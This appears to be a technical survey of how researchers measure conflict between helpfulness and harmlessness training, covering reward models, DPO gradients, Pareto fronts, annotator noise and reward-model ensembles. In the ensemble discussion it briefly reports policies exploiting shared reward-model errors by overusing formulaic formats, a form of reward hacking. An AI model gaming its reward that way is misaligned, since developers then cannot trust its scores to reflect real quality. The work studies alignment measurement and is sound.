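# Measuring where helpfulness and harmlessness training conflict

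## Helpfulness training, harmlessness training and what counts as a conflict

Companies that build AI assistants start with a language model that can continue any text, then train it further on people's judgments of its responses, mainly how helpful and harmless they are. A response is helpful if it does what the user needs, and harmless if it injures nobody and gives nobody the means to injure others. For most requests, such as translating a sentence, a single response can be both. But for some requests the most helpful response is also the most harmful, so training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness push the model in different directions.

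Researchers look for such requests by comparing the scores that two sets of judgments imply for the same responses, or the directions in which two training objectives would move the model. They also look at how the scores vary together across a model's own responses, and at the curve of outcomes that different compromises produce. Researchers call all of this finding conflicts, but the word "conflict" covers at least three different situations, and a method that detects one can miss the others.

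### Preference pairs and reward models

Both kinds of training use preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response is better on a stated objective. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic that reported a tension between the two aims. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two candidate replies at every turn. In the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the other reply was treated as better for training. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A harmlessness label therefore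 records what one paid worker considered harmful, and even a precise-looking score built from thousands of these labels depends on such individual judgements.

A label only marks a winner, while training needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

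$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces this score. Developers fit it by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

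The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. A helpfulness score of 6 therefore means nothing by itself, and nothing in the training puts it on the same scale as a harmlessness score of 6. If annotators split evenly over which of two responses is less harmful, the best-fitting scores are equal. They would also be equal if every annotator thought the responses equally safe and picked at random, so the scores don't distinguish disagreement from indifference.

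Developers can train one reward model on both kinds of label or a separate one on each. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, did both, training fifty-four small reward models on the public version of Anthropic's data. In their opening example, a request for an email address, the harmlessness model scores a refusal higher, while the helpfulness and mixed models score the reply that supplies the information higher. The mixed models also did worse than the specialised ones on many tests. More importantly for measuring conflict, a mixed model's score combines the two judgments, so it can't show where they disagree.

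When helpfulness and harmlessness are labelled separately, a pair of responses conflicts if one is labelled more helpful and the other more harmless. Such pairs are common. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 53.83% of the pairs conflict in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions with a label for each objective.

That figure is weak evidence of how many of the questions pose a dilemma. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a conflicting pair in which both replies are refusals. A user had asked for a senator's home address, and both replies ended with the same sentence declining to give it. One scored 0.25 higher on helpfulness and the other 2.69 higher on harmlessness. Vu and colleagues attribute this to phrasing, and it is hard to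 see another explanation.

### Training the policy

The model in training is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

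Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty exists because a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards text that scores well but reads badly, or collapse onto a few stock answers. The strength needed varies. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001 and suspected they could have dropped the penalty altogether.

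With two reward models, developers usually replace $r$ with a weighted sum, $w\,r_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{harmless}}$. They choose $w$ according to how much helpfulness they will give up for a given gain in safety, and the same $w$ applies to every prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

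$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and in practice nobody can afford to compute it. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

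The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as Bradley–Terry takes the gap between two responses. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

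Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. Helpfulness and harmlessness each have their own loss, with their own labels. DPO in its basic form trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas RLHF trains on responses sampled from the current policy, and this difference affects what a conflict looks like.

### Gradients and the Pareto front

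Both methods adjust a model's parameters $\theta$, which are billions of numbers, in small steps. The gradient $g$ of a loss lists the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient, from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

Now suppose the step follows the helpfulness gradient $g_H$. To a first approximation, the harmlessness loss changes by $-\eta\, g_H \cdot g_S$, where $g_S$ is the gradient of the harmlessness loss. If the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is positive, the step reduces both losses. If it is negative, the step reduces the helpfulness loss but increases the harmlessness loss. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, defined conflicting gradients this way for networks that learn several tasks together, and added that such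 a conflict does no damage on its own. Even when the cosine is negative, some other direction reduces both losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

In DPO, when helpfulness and harmlessness favour different responses in a pair, their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Vu and colleagues write the gradient for one labelled pair as $(q - Y)\,h$. Here $q$ is the probability, by the policy's own implicit scores, that the first response is better, and $Y$ is 1 if the label picks the first response and 0 if it picks the second. The vector $h$ depends on the model and the pair but not on the objective. If helpfulness favours the first response and harmlessness the second, the two gradients are $-(1-q)\,h$ and $q\,h$. Their cosine is −1 for any model, however trivial or serious the disagreement. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness, they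 sum to $(q - w)\,h$, so training on that pair stops changing the policy when $q = w$. If the weights are equal and the policy starts as a copy of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $q$ is already $1/2$, so the gradients cancel and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

Gradients describe the next training step, while dominance, an idea from economics and optimization, helps researchers describe where training could end up. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so improving one objective from any point on the front makes the other worse. Researchers can plot the front for whole models, using average helpfulness and average harmlessness, or for the possible responses to a single prompt.

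In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also use a weaker notion, Pareto criticality. A model is Pareto critical if no small change to its parameters improves every objective. Every model on the front is Pareto critical, given smooth losses and no hard limits on the parameters, but a model can also be Pareto critical when a much better one exists farther away in parameter space.

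### Two prompts

Two prompts with invented scores illustrate the difference. Responses are scored from 0 to 10 on both objectives, and higher is better, so a high harmlessness score means a safe response. The listed responses are assumed to be the only ones possible.

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Which household cleaners must not be mixed? | Full chemical explanation | 9 | 3 |
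| | Refusal | 1 | 8 |
| | List of combinations to avoid, with first aid | 8 | 7 |
| | Vague warning | 4 | 6 |
| B: What is this private person's home address? | Gives the address | 9 | 0 |
| | Refusal | 2 | 9 |
| | Gives the neighbourhood only | 5 | 4 |

For Prompt A, one answer does well on both measures. The best available scores are 9 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness, and the list of combinations falls one point short of each. For Prompt B, the best available scores are 9 on both measures, but no answer comes close to both. Refusing falls seven points short on helpfulness, giving the address falls nine points short on harmlessness, and naming the neighbourhood is mediocre on both.

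Simple counts barely reflect this. All three pairs of B's responses conflict, as do five of A's six pairs. The exception is the list and the vague warning, because the list dominates the vague warning. Each prompt also has three responses on its Pareto front, namely all of B's and all of A's except the vague warning.

Li and colleagues propose resolving a conflicting pair by finding a third response that scores higher than both of the originals on every objective. Even A stays unresolved by this test, because the list scores one point lower than the explanation on helpfulness and one point lower than the refusal on harmlessness. Anyone who says that A is fine and B is not needs to specify how far below the best scores a response can fall and still be acceptable.

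Real scores show the same two patterns as the invented table, but it is harder to be sure that a prompt belongs with B. For the senator's address, Vu and colleagues report 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness when the model supplied a purported address, against −0.46 and 15.13 when it declined, which looks like B. (These are raw reward-model outputs, so helpfulness and harmlessness are on different scales.) Another of their prompts asks how to make a phishing site more sophisticated. A bare refusal scored −5.06 for helpfulness and 18.50 for harmlessness. A refusal that went on to offer guidance on collecting user data legitimately scored 11.81 and 12.31, gaining almost 17 points of helpfulness and losing about 6 of harmlessness. Someone who had sampled only bare refusals and compliant answers would have put this prompt with B too. For a real prompt, the claim that no response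 does well on both covers every possible response, so the next one sampled may refute it.

### Three things called conflict

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict locally if, at a particular model's next training step, improving one would worsen the other. Suppose a model answers prompt A with the full explanation half the time and a refusal the other half. Its average scores are 5 for helpfulness and 5.5 for harmlessness. If training shifts ten percentage points of probability towards the explanation, helpfulness rises to 5.8 and harmlessness falls to 5.0. A shift the other way does the reverse, so the objectives conflict for this model. Now suppose a different model gives the vague warning half the time and the list the other half. Shifting ten points towards the list raises helpfulness from 6 to 6.4 and harmlessness from 6.5 to 6.6, so the objectives don't conflict for this model, even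 though the prompt and the scores for each response are the same.

Lu and Jiang (2026) derive a general form of this dependence on the current policy in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. Whether a training step improves an objective depends on the covariance, across the model's current responses, between that objective's reward and the combined score that training maximises. The sign of this covariance can change as the policy changes, even when the objectives have no inherent conflict on the Pareto front.

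A doesn't seem to trouble people much either, judging by one developer's published reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists dangerous mixtures of household chemicals among requests that can be especially difficult to weigh. Anthropic largely settles the matter by imagining 1,000 different people sending a similar question. Most are curious or worried about safety, and the facts are freely available, so it is "probably fine" to say which chemicals not to combine and why. A request for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases calls for more hesitation. The first model's trouble with A is therefore only a local conflict, which a developer could end by adding the list of combinations to the model's repertoire.

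Lasting conflict is opposition that remains whatever response one considers, because no response comes close to the best on both objectives. B has it by construction. Yet a local measurement can fail to show it. Suppose a model in RLHF already refuses B every time. All its sampled responses are then refusals with the same two scores, neither reward gives training anything to prefer, and both gradients for that prompt are zero. (A stored DPO pair that sets the address against the refusal would still produce opposite gradients, so the reading depends on the training method as well as on the model.)

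A lasting conflict can also be easy for people to resolve. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife so that they can kill their sister. No answer can both serve that purpose and be safe, so the helpfulness and harmlessness scores would be as far apart as the scale allows. Almost everyone, including Anthropic, would refuse without hesitation.

A hard case is an input on which informed people disagree about how to balance helpfulness and harm, or find the balance difficult to judge. It can occur without any conflict in the scores. In one of Anthropic's difficult examples, a user who claims to be a doctor asks about maximum doses of a medicine, and the model can't verify the claim. Suppose one response states the limits and another sends the user to a pharmacist. Annotators agree that the first is more helpful but divide evenly on harm, some thinking of the patients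 a doctor has to treat and others of a person at risk who has made up the credentials. Bradley–Terry turns that even split into equal harmlessness scores. The first response is then best on helpfulness and tied for best on harmlessness, so the scores show neither a trade-off nor the annotators' disagreement.

The test for each of the methods that follow is therefore whether it picks out B without also flagging A, for whichever model is being trained. The test doesn't depend on whether people would agree with the result. B may well be closer to the knife case than to the doctor case, in that the two objectives can't be reconciled and almost everyone, if asked, would say to refuse.

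## Comparing reward scores for the same responses

The most direct way to look for conflicts is to score the same responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness, then find pairs of responses that the two scores rank in opposite orders. This requires only the responses and two reward models, so a researcher can do it without access to the policy's parameters.

### The sign test

The researcher samples several responses to each prompt, scores them all on both objectives and compares them two at a time. Each pair has a helpfulness margin and a harmlessness margin:

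$$\Delta_H = r_H(x,y_1) - r_H(x,y_2), \qquad \Delta_S = r_S(x,y_1) - r_S(x,y_2)$$

A pair of responses conflicts if its helpfulness and harmlessness margins have opposite signs. A prompt with $k$ responses has $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected three to six different responses to each prompt, giving three to fifteen pairs.

Subtracting one response's score from the other's cancels the arbitrary constant in a Bradley–Terry model's scores for a prompt. Multiplying the scores by a positive number doesn't change the sign of that difference, so comparing only the signs works without a common scale. But this test counts every disagreement equally, including the one between the two refusals to give out the senator's address, whose helpfulness scores differed by only 0.25. To exclude such pairs, the researcher has to set a minimum margin, which should mean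 roughly the same thing on both objectives.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, convert scores in the standard way, by subtracting a model's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from responses set aside for this purpose. They add that ranks are no substitute if one wants to add or compare amounts. With a well-calibrated Bradley–Terry model, one can instead convert each margin into the share of people expected to prefer the first response. A margin of 0.25 becomes 56%, which is only a slight preference. Neither conversion measures how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of harm.

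The results for a prompt boil down to two numbers, the share of its pairs that conflict and the rank correlation between the two scores. Spearman's version of the correlation is 1 if both objectives rank the responses identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. For prompt A, the question about household cleaners, five of six pairs conflict and the correlation is −0.8. For prompt B, the request for a home address, all three pairs conflict and the correlation is −1. (Kendall's rank correlation adds nothing here. Without ties it equals one minus twice the share of conflicting pairs.)

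The sign test flags both prompts, and the gap between −0.8 and −1 is too small to rely on. With three responses, Spearman's correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. Both summaries also leave out the most important fact about prompt A, that one response comes within a point of the best score on each objective.

Some studies instead correlate the scores across prompts, which does not measure conflict within a prompt. Both scores can be higher on prompts that a model handles well, so the correlation can be high even if the objectives oppose each other on every prompt. With Bradley–Terry models, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores also affects the correlation.

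Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested how well such numbers predict the outcome of training. For seven pairs of objectives, each combining helpfulness with a quality other than harmlessness, they measured the share of conflicting pairs in the training data and the correlation across 400 prompts with one response each. They then trained models with a multi-objective version of DPO at several weightings and checked whether both scores rose.

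The predictions mostly held for HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. Helpfulness and correctness conflicted on 2.7% of pairs, and both improved at every weighting. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted on 77.4%, and in the main runs no weighting improved both. The predictions failed for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. No weighting improved both objectives, even though conflict shares were below 20% and correlations were above 0.8. Much of this failure arose because the trained models had started to write very long, repetitive answers, some averaging about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked the repetition, both scores went up. This is modest evidence, with one training run per setting, but it suggests that a drop in a reward score does not necessarily mean that values conflict.

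### Which conflicts the data can show

Each pair of responses in HH-RLHF, the public version of the data that Bai and colleagues collected, is labeled for either helpfulness or harmlessness, because workers judged helpfulness in ordinary conversations and harmlessness in provocative ones. A researcher therefore can't identify conflicting pairs from the labels alone. Finding them requires training a reward model on each half of the data and scoring the same responses with both, so at least one model has to score responses to a kind of prompt absent from its training data.

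Bai and colleagues found that a model trained mainly on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other. On the harmlessness pairs, the helpfulness model usually gave a higher score to the reply that a worker had marked as more harmful. This amounts to a sign test between human labels and a model's scores. It is decent evidence that the two kinds of training conflict on provocative prompts, but much weaker evidence that they conflict on any particular prompt. A model trained to score compliance highly on ordinary requests may simply do the same on requests where no one would call compliance helpful. The two sets of conversations also differ in that replies tended to get better over the course of a helpfulness conversation and worse over a harmlessness one, which Bai and colleagues suspected caused subtle problems in training.

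Treating every "rejected" response in the combined helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF as harmful will produce many wrong labels. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which the rejected response is a refusal, because the worker was judging helpfulness. When GPT-4o-mini classified 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, it labeled 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe.

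PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, has both labels on the same pair, so there one can count conflicts directly. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, describe how 28 full-time workers labelled it with help from GPT-4. The work had three steps:

1. Workers checked each response, together with its question, against 19 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and cybercrime. The response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Unsafe responses also got one of three severity levels.
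2. Workers then saw two responses to the same prompt, with the safety labels attached, and judged separately which was more helpful and which was more harmless. The guidelines for helpfulness put accuracy first, then the amount of relevant information and whether the response followed instructions.
3. GPT-4 inspected 20% of the labelled data and sent back any batch in which fewer than 80% of the labels passed. A human team then sampled 10%, and researchers made a final check of 5–10%, both with a threshold of 85%.

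The finished dataset has 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. Some comparisons have separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, while others have a single overall judgment, so only those with separate labels are useful here.

Two examples from the paper show that a conflicting pair need not pose a dilemma. In one, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how, and the other declines and recommends a lawyer. The workers judged the second response both more helpful and more harmless, so the pair doesn't conflict, even though the request seems to set helpfulness against harmlessness. In the other example, a user asks how to break into a government database, and both responses explain how. The workers judged the more detailed response more helpful and the other more harmless, so this pair does conflict, even though both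 responses are unsafe and a developer would want neither.

The second type may be common. A harmlessness label in PKU-SafeRLHF marks the safer of two responses, even if both are unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used GPT-4o-mini to classify 43,452 pairs and found that 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe.

Dai and colleagues train the harmlessness model on safe and unsafe labels as well as on comparisons, so that zero on its scale marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. An ordinary Bradley–Terry score has no such fixed point. Researchers can use this boundary to separate conflicts between two unsafe responses from conflicts between a safe and an unsafe one, though the model put only about 86% of test responses on the correct side.

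The results also depend on the choice of prompts and responses. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, under instructions to violate a safety guideline, so the dataset can't show how often ordinary requests cause conflict. Ji and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to make the responses more varied, then chose pairs with low similarity. This helps with a prompt such as B, because when a policy has already learned to refuse, all its responses are refusals and the sign test compares only their wording.

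### How much the labels can be trusted

Ji and colleagues compared the judgments of crowdworkers, the quality control team, project managers, researchers and GPT-4. Agreement between any two groups ranged from 82.3% to 88.2%. These figures don't separate helpfulness from harmlessness. The workers could also see GPT-4's recommended labels and analysis when they decided, which may have raised agreement.

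For the Safe RLHF data, Dai and colleagues report much lower agreement between workers, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Asking for one overall judgment lowered it to 61.65%, which is a good reason to ask the two questions separately. Even then, workers make enough errors to produce many false conflicts. Suppose that each worker picks the correct response with a fixed probability and that errors are independent. Agreement of 69.00% then implies that workers are right about 81% of the time on helpfulness, and 66.53% implies about 79% on safety. If helpfulness and harmlessness never conflicted, a single worker would still choose different responses on the two questions for roughly 32% of pairs.

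Errors also hide real conflicts, so noise pulls the measured share towards 50%. Two unrelated sets of labels would also give 50%. Li and colleagues found a share of 53.83% in BeaverTails, a sibling of PKU-SafeRLHF. This could come from very noisy labels, or from a mixture of prompts on which the objectives agree and prompts on which they clash, as easily as from the strong conflict that they infer from a share above half. For comparison, the share in HelpSteer was 12–18%, even though Li and colleagues counted a pair as conflicting if any two of three to five objectives disagreed.

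The PKU-SafeRLHF paper doesn't report what share of its pairs conflict. Vu and colleagues found conflicts in 50–60% of the pairs their method selected for labelling, but the method tends to select conflicting pairs, so the figure is a poor estimate for the whole dataset.

### Using several reward models

Reward models also make errors, so an apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness on a pair of responses may come from an error in one of the two models' scores. Dai and colleagues trained their models on data pooled from three rounds of labelling. The models ranked test pairs in the same order as the annotators 73.95% of the time for helpfulness and 70.44% for harmlessness.

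The usual check is to train an ensemble, meaning several reward models for the same objective that differ in their random seed and sometimes in their sample of the data. *RewardUQ* (2026), which reviews ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, describes ensembles as the predominant approach. The average over the models gives the margin, and the spread between them gives its standard error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and nothing else is known about the pair, the probability of a true conflict is

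$$P = \Phi(a)\,\Phi(-b) + \Phi(-a)\,\Phi(b), \qquad a = \frac{\Delta_H}{s_H}, \quad b = \frac{\Delta_S}{s_S}$$

where $s_H$ and $s_S$ are the standard errors and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

For example, if the helpfulness margin is +2.0 with a standard error of 0.5, and the harmlessness margin is −0.3 with a standard error of 0.6, then $a = 4$ and $b = -0.5$. The first response is almost certainly more helpful, and the probability that it is less harmless is $\Phi(0.5)$, or 0.69. The probability that the pair truly conflicts is therefore also about 0.69.

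All of the doubt comes from the harmlessness scores. If the ensemble has five harmlessness models, a standard error of 0.6 means a standard deviation of about 1.3 between them, so about two models in five would put the responses in the opposite order. With a single harmlessness model, whether a researcher recorded a conflict would have depended on the seed. Cutting the standard error to 0.2 would raise the probability to 0.93 if the margin stayed the same, but that would take nine times as many models with independent errors.

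They usually aren't. Afrin and Shihab give the variance of the average error for $J$ models, each with error variance $\sigma^2$ and with an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{J}$$

Adding more models never brings the variance below $\rho\sigma^2$. In tests with models from several families, four models reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent models would, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

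This affects the calculation above in a second way, because errors that all the models share don't show up in the spread between them. With four models and a correlation of 0.56, the true standard error is about 2.4 times the one estimated from the spread. Applying this correction to both margins in the example lowers the probability of a true conflict from 0.69 to about 0.57. The figure of 1.5 may be too pessimistic, though, because Afrin and Shihab had to measure errors against another learned model. They show that noise in such a reference model is indistinguishable from an error that all the models share.

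Analysing the scores alone provably cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If every helpfulness model overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are identical to those that perfectly accurate models would give if long answers really were that much better. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human labels. This is a serious problem for finding conflicts, because if all the helpfulness models favour length and all the harmlessness models favour curt refusals, the two ensembles will agree on many conflicts that don't exist.

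How much reward models agree depends partly on whether they share the same pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, including on their mistakes. Even in ensembles with varied pretraining, the models shared some errors, and policies trained for helpfulness exploited these by overusing formulaic answer formats.

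Eisenstein and colleagues also found that, on a summarization task, the reward models agreed less with each other as RLHF went on, because the policy's outputs moved away from the reward models' training data. A list of conflicts therefore becomes less reliable as the policy changes, even if the reward models stay the same.

Ensembles that take less compute vary less. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used ten output layers on top of one shared language model, with 20,480 trainable parameters in all. The ten sets of scores still disagreed on the same responses, so this method captures part of the uncertainty. But any mistake in how the shared model represents a response affects all ten sets of scores.

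Margins seem to be a better basis for this kind of check than single scores. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied a different task with the same problem, using ensembles of language models to simulate users. All the simulators shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Disagreement between them was still a fairly good guide to which estimates were wrong when they were estimating a difference between two quantities, but it was clearly worse when they were estimating a single level. This fits the algebra, because an error that affects both sides equally cancels out of a difference. Errors that favour one response over the other remain, and these are the errors that produce false conflicts.

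### A conflict score for a whole dataset

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, proposed a measure that compares reward models before and after extra training instead of comparing two scores for the same response. They called it Alignment Dimension Conflict. First they train one reward model on a whole dataset and record its accuracy $u_s$ on each dimension $s$, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. They then make a copy for each dimension $i$, fine-tune it further on that dimension alone, and record its new accuracy $\bar u_{i,s}$ on all the others. With $n$ dimensions, the measure is the average squared loss:

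$$\mathrm{ADC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s \neq i}\Big(\min\{\bar u_{i,s} - u_s,\; 0\}\Big)^2$$

Gains in accuracy count as zero. If extra training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 10 percentage points, and extra training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 8 points, the mean squared drop is (100 + 64)/2 = 82.

Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data scored 85.04 and UltraFeedback 67.23. Hummer, a dataset Wu and colleagues designed to have little conflict, scored 14.35, or 11.04 with a sampling scheme that gives more training to whichever dimension is lagging. Squaring exaggerates the contrast. If the accuracies are in percentage points, the typical losses in accuracy are about 9, 8, 4 and 3 points, respectively.

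The losses may not come from conflict. Anthropic's data has the highest score, although none of its pairs has more than one label, so the labels on a pair can't conflict. Extra training on hostile conversations may simply make a reward model worse at judging ordinary ones. Hummer has six dimensions (accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity), but harmlessness isn't one of them. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 refine a longer list to minimise conflict, and assigned each pair to the dimension on which GPT-4 rated the two responses furthest apart. Some of the improvement must come from leaving out harmlessness, the objective most likely to clash with the rest.

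The measure may still be useful for rating datasets, for example to someone who wants to specialise a reward model without making it worse for other purposes. But each published score is an average over thousands of prompts, so it can't separate A from B. A researcher could go back to the individual test pairs, find those that the reward model ordered correctly before the extra fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards, and treat them as candidates for conflict.

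## Comparing gradient directions

Reward scores show which of two responses each objective favours, but not how training would change the policy, because that also depends on the policy's parameters. Comparing gradients shows this, at least for one small step, so a negative cosine between the true gradients is by definition a local conflict. However, a measured cosine may reflect only the choice of data rather than the objectives, and it may not be able to identify the particular inputs where they conflict.

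### From two losses to a cosine

The researcher takes some preference pairs with labels for both objectives, computes the helpfulness loss and runs a backward pass, which works back through the network to find the gradient $g_H$. A second backward pass, from the harmlessness loss, gives $g_S$. The cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos(g_H, g_S) = \frac{g_H \cdot g_S}{\|g_H\|\,\|g_S\|}$$

The main obstacle is memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes up about 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so storing one for each of several thousand prompts is impractical. Many researchers train only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model, and compute gradients for those alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and harmlessness and used only the last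 layer's gradients to decide how to combine the two objectives. This saves memory and compute, but the last layer's gradients may agree while those in earlier layers conflict.

Vu and colleagues shorten the adapter gradients further by random projection. They multiply each gradient by the same random matrix, which produces a much shorter vector and roughly preserves the angles between gradients. This adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ to the cosine between nearly perpendicular gradients, where $d$ is the number of entries in the short vector. The error is about 0.03 for $d = 1{,}000$, which is larger than many of the cosines reported below, and 0.01 for $d = 10{,}000$. Averaging the short vectors gives the same result as projecting the average gradient, so a researcher can store one short vector per pair and objective and later compute the cosine for any prompt, batch or dataset.

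A cosine for a whole dataset describes the two training objectives overall, but it can't identify the inputs where they conflict. A cosine for a single prompt can, but it is based on only a few responses. Long responses can also dominate an average, so Vu and colleagues scale each pair's direction to the same magnitude.

Both gradients should come from the same kind of examples. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows this for networks that predict several properties of molecules. On a dataset of drug side effects, where every molecule had a label for every property, gradient cosines had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured relationships between properties. When the molecules were split into subsets with less and less overlap, this correlation fell steadily because the gradients increasingly reflected differences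 between the molecules. The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF have no overlap, so a cosine between their gradients compares ordinary conversations with hostile ones as much as it compares the two objectives.

### What one pair or one prompt can show

On a single pair, a researcher can work out the cosine between the two objectives' DPO gradients from the labels, without running the model. Each gradient is $(q - Y)\,h$, where $q$ is the policy's implicit probability that the first response is better, $Y$ is the objective's label, and $h$ is the same for both objectives. The cosine is therefore −1 if the labels differ and +1 if they agree.

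Soft labels make the policy matter. A soft label replaces $Y$ with a probability $p$, such as the share of annotators who prefer the first response, and the cosine becomes

$$\cos(g_H, g_S) = \operatorname{sign}\big[(q - p_H)(q - p_S)\big]$$

Suppose the targets are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, so the objectives favour different responses. If $q = 0.95$, the policy's preference for the first response exceeds both targets, so both gradients lower $q$ and the cosine is +1. If $q = 0.6$, the helpfulness gradient raises $q$ and the harmlessness gradient lowers it, so the cosine is −1. The gradients oppose each other only when $q$ lies between the targets. Objectives that favour the same response can therefore also conflict. With targets of 0.9 and 0.7 and $q = 0.8$, the cosine is again −1.

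Training tends to move the policy into that interval. With equal weights, the gradients for targets of 0.9 and 0.4 cancel at $q = 0.65$, where the cosine is −1. The same can happen with whole datasets. Training on a weighted sum of two losses settles where $w\,g_H + (1-w)\,g_S = 0$, and unless both gradients are zero there, they must point in opposite directions. The cosine over the full training data therefore approaches −1 as training converges, even if the final policy is nearly optimal for each objective. Researchers should only compare cosines taken at similar stages of training.

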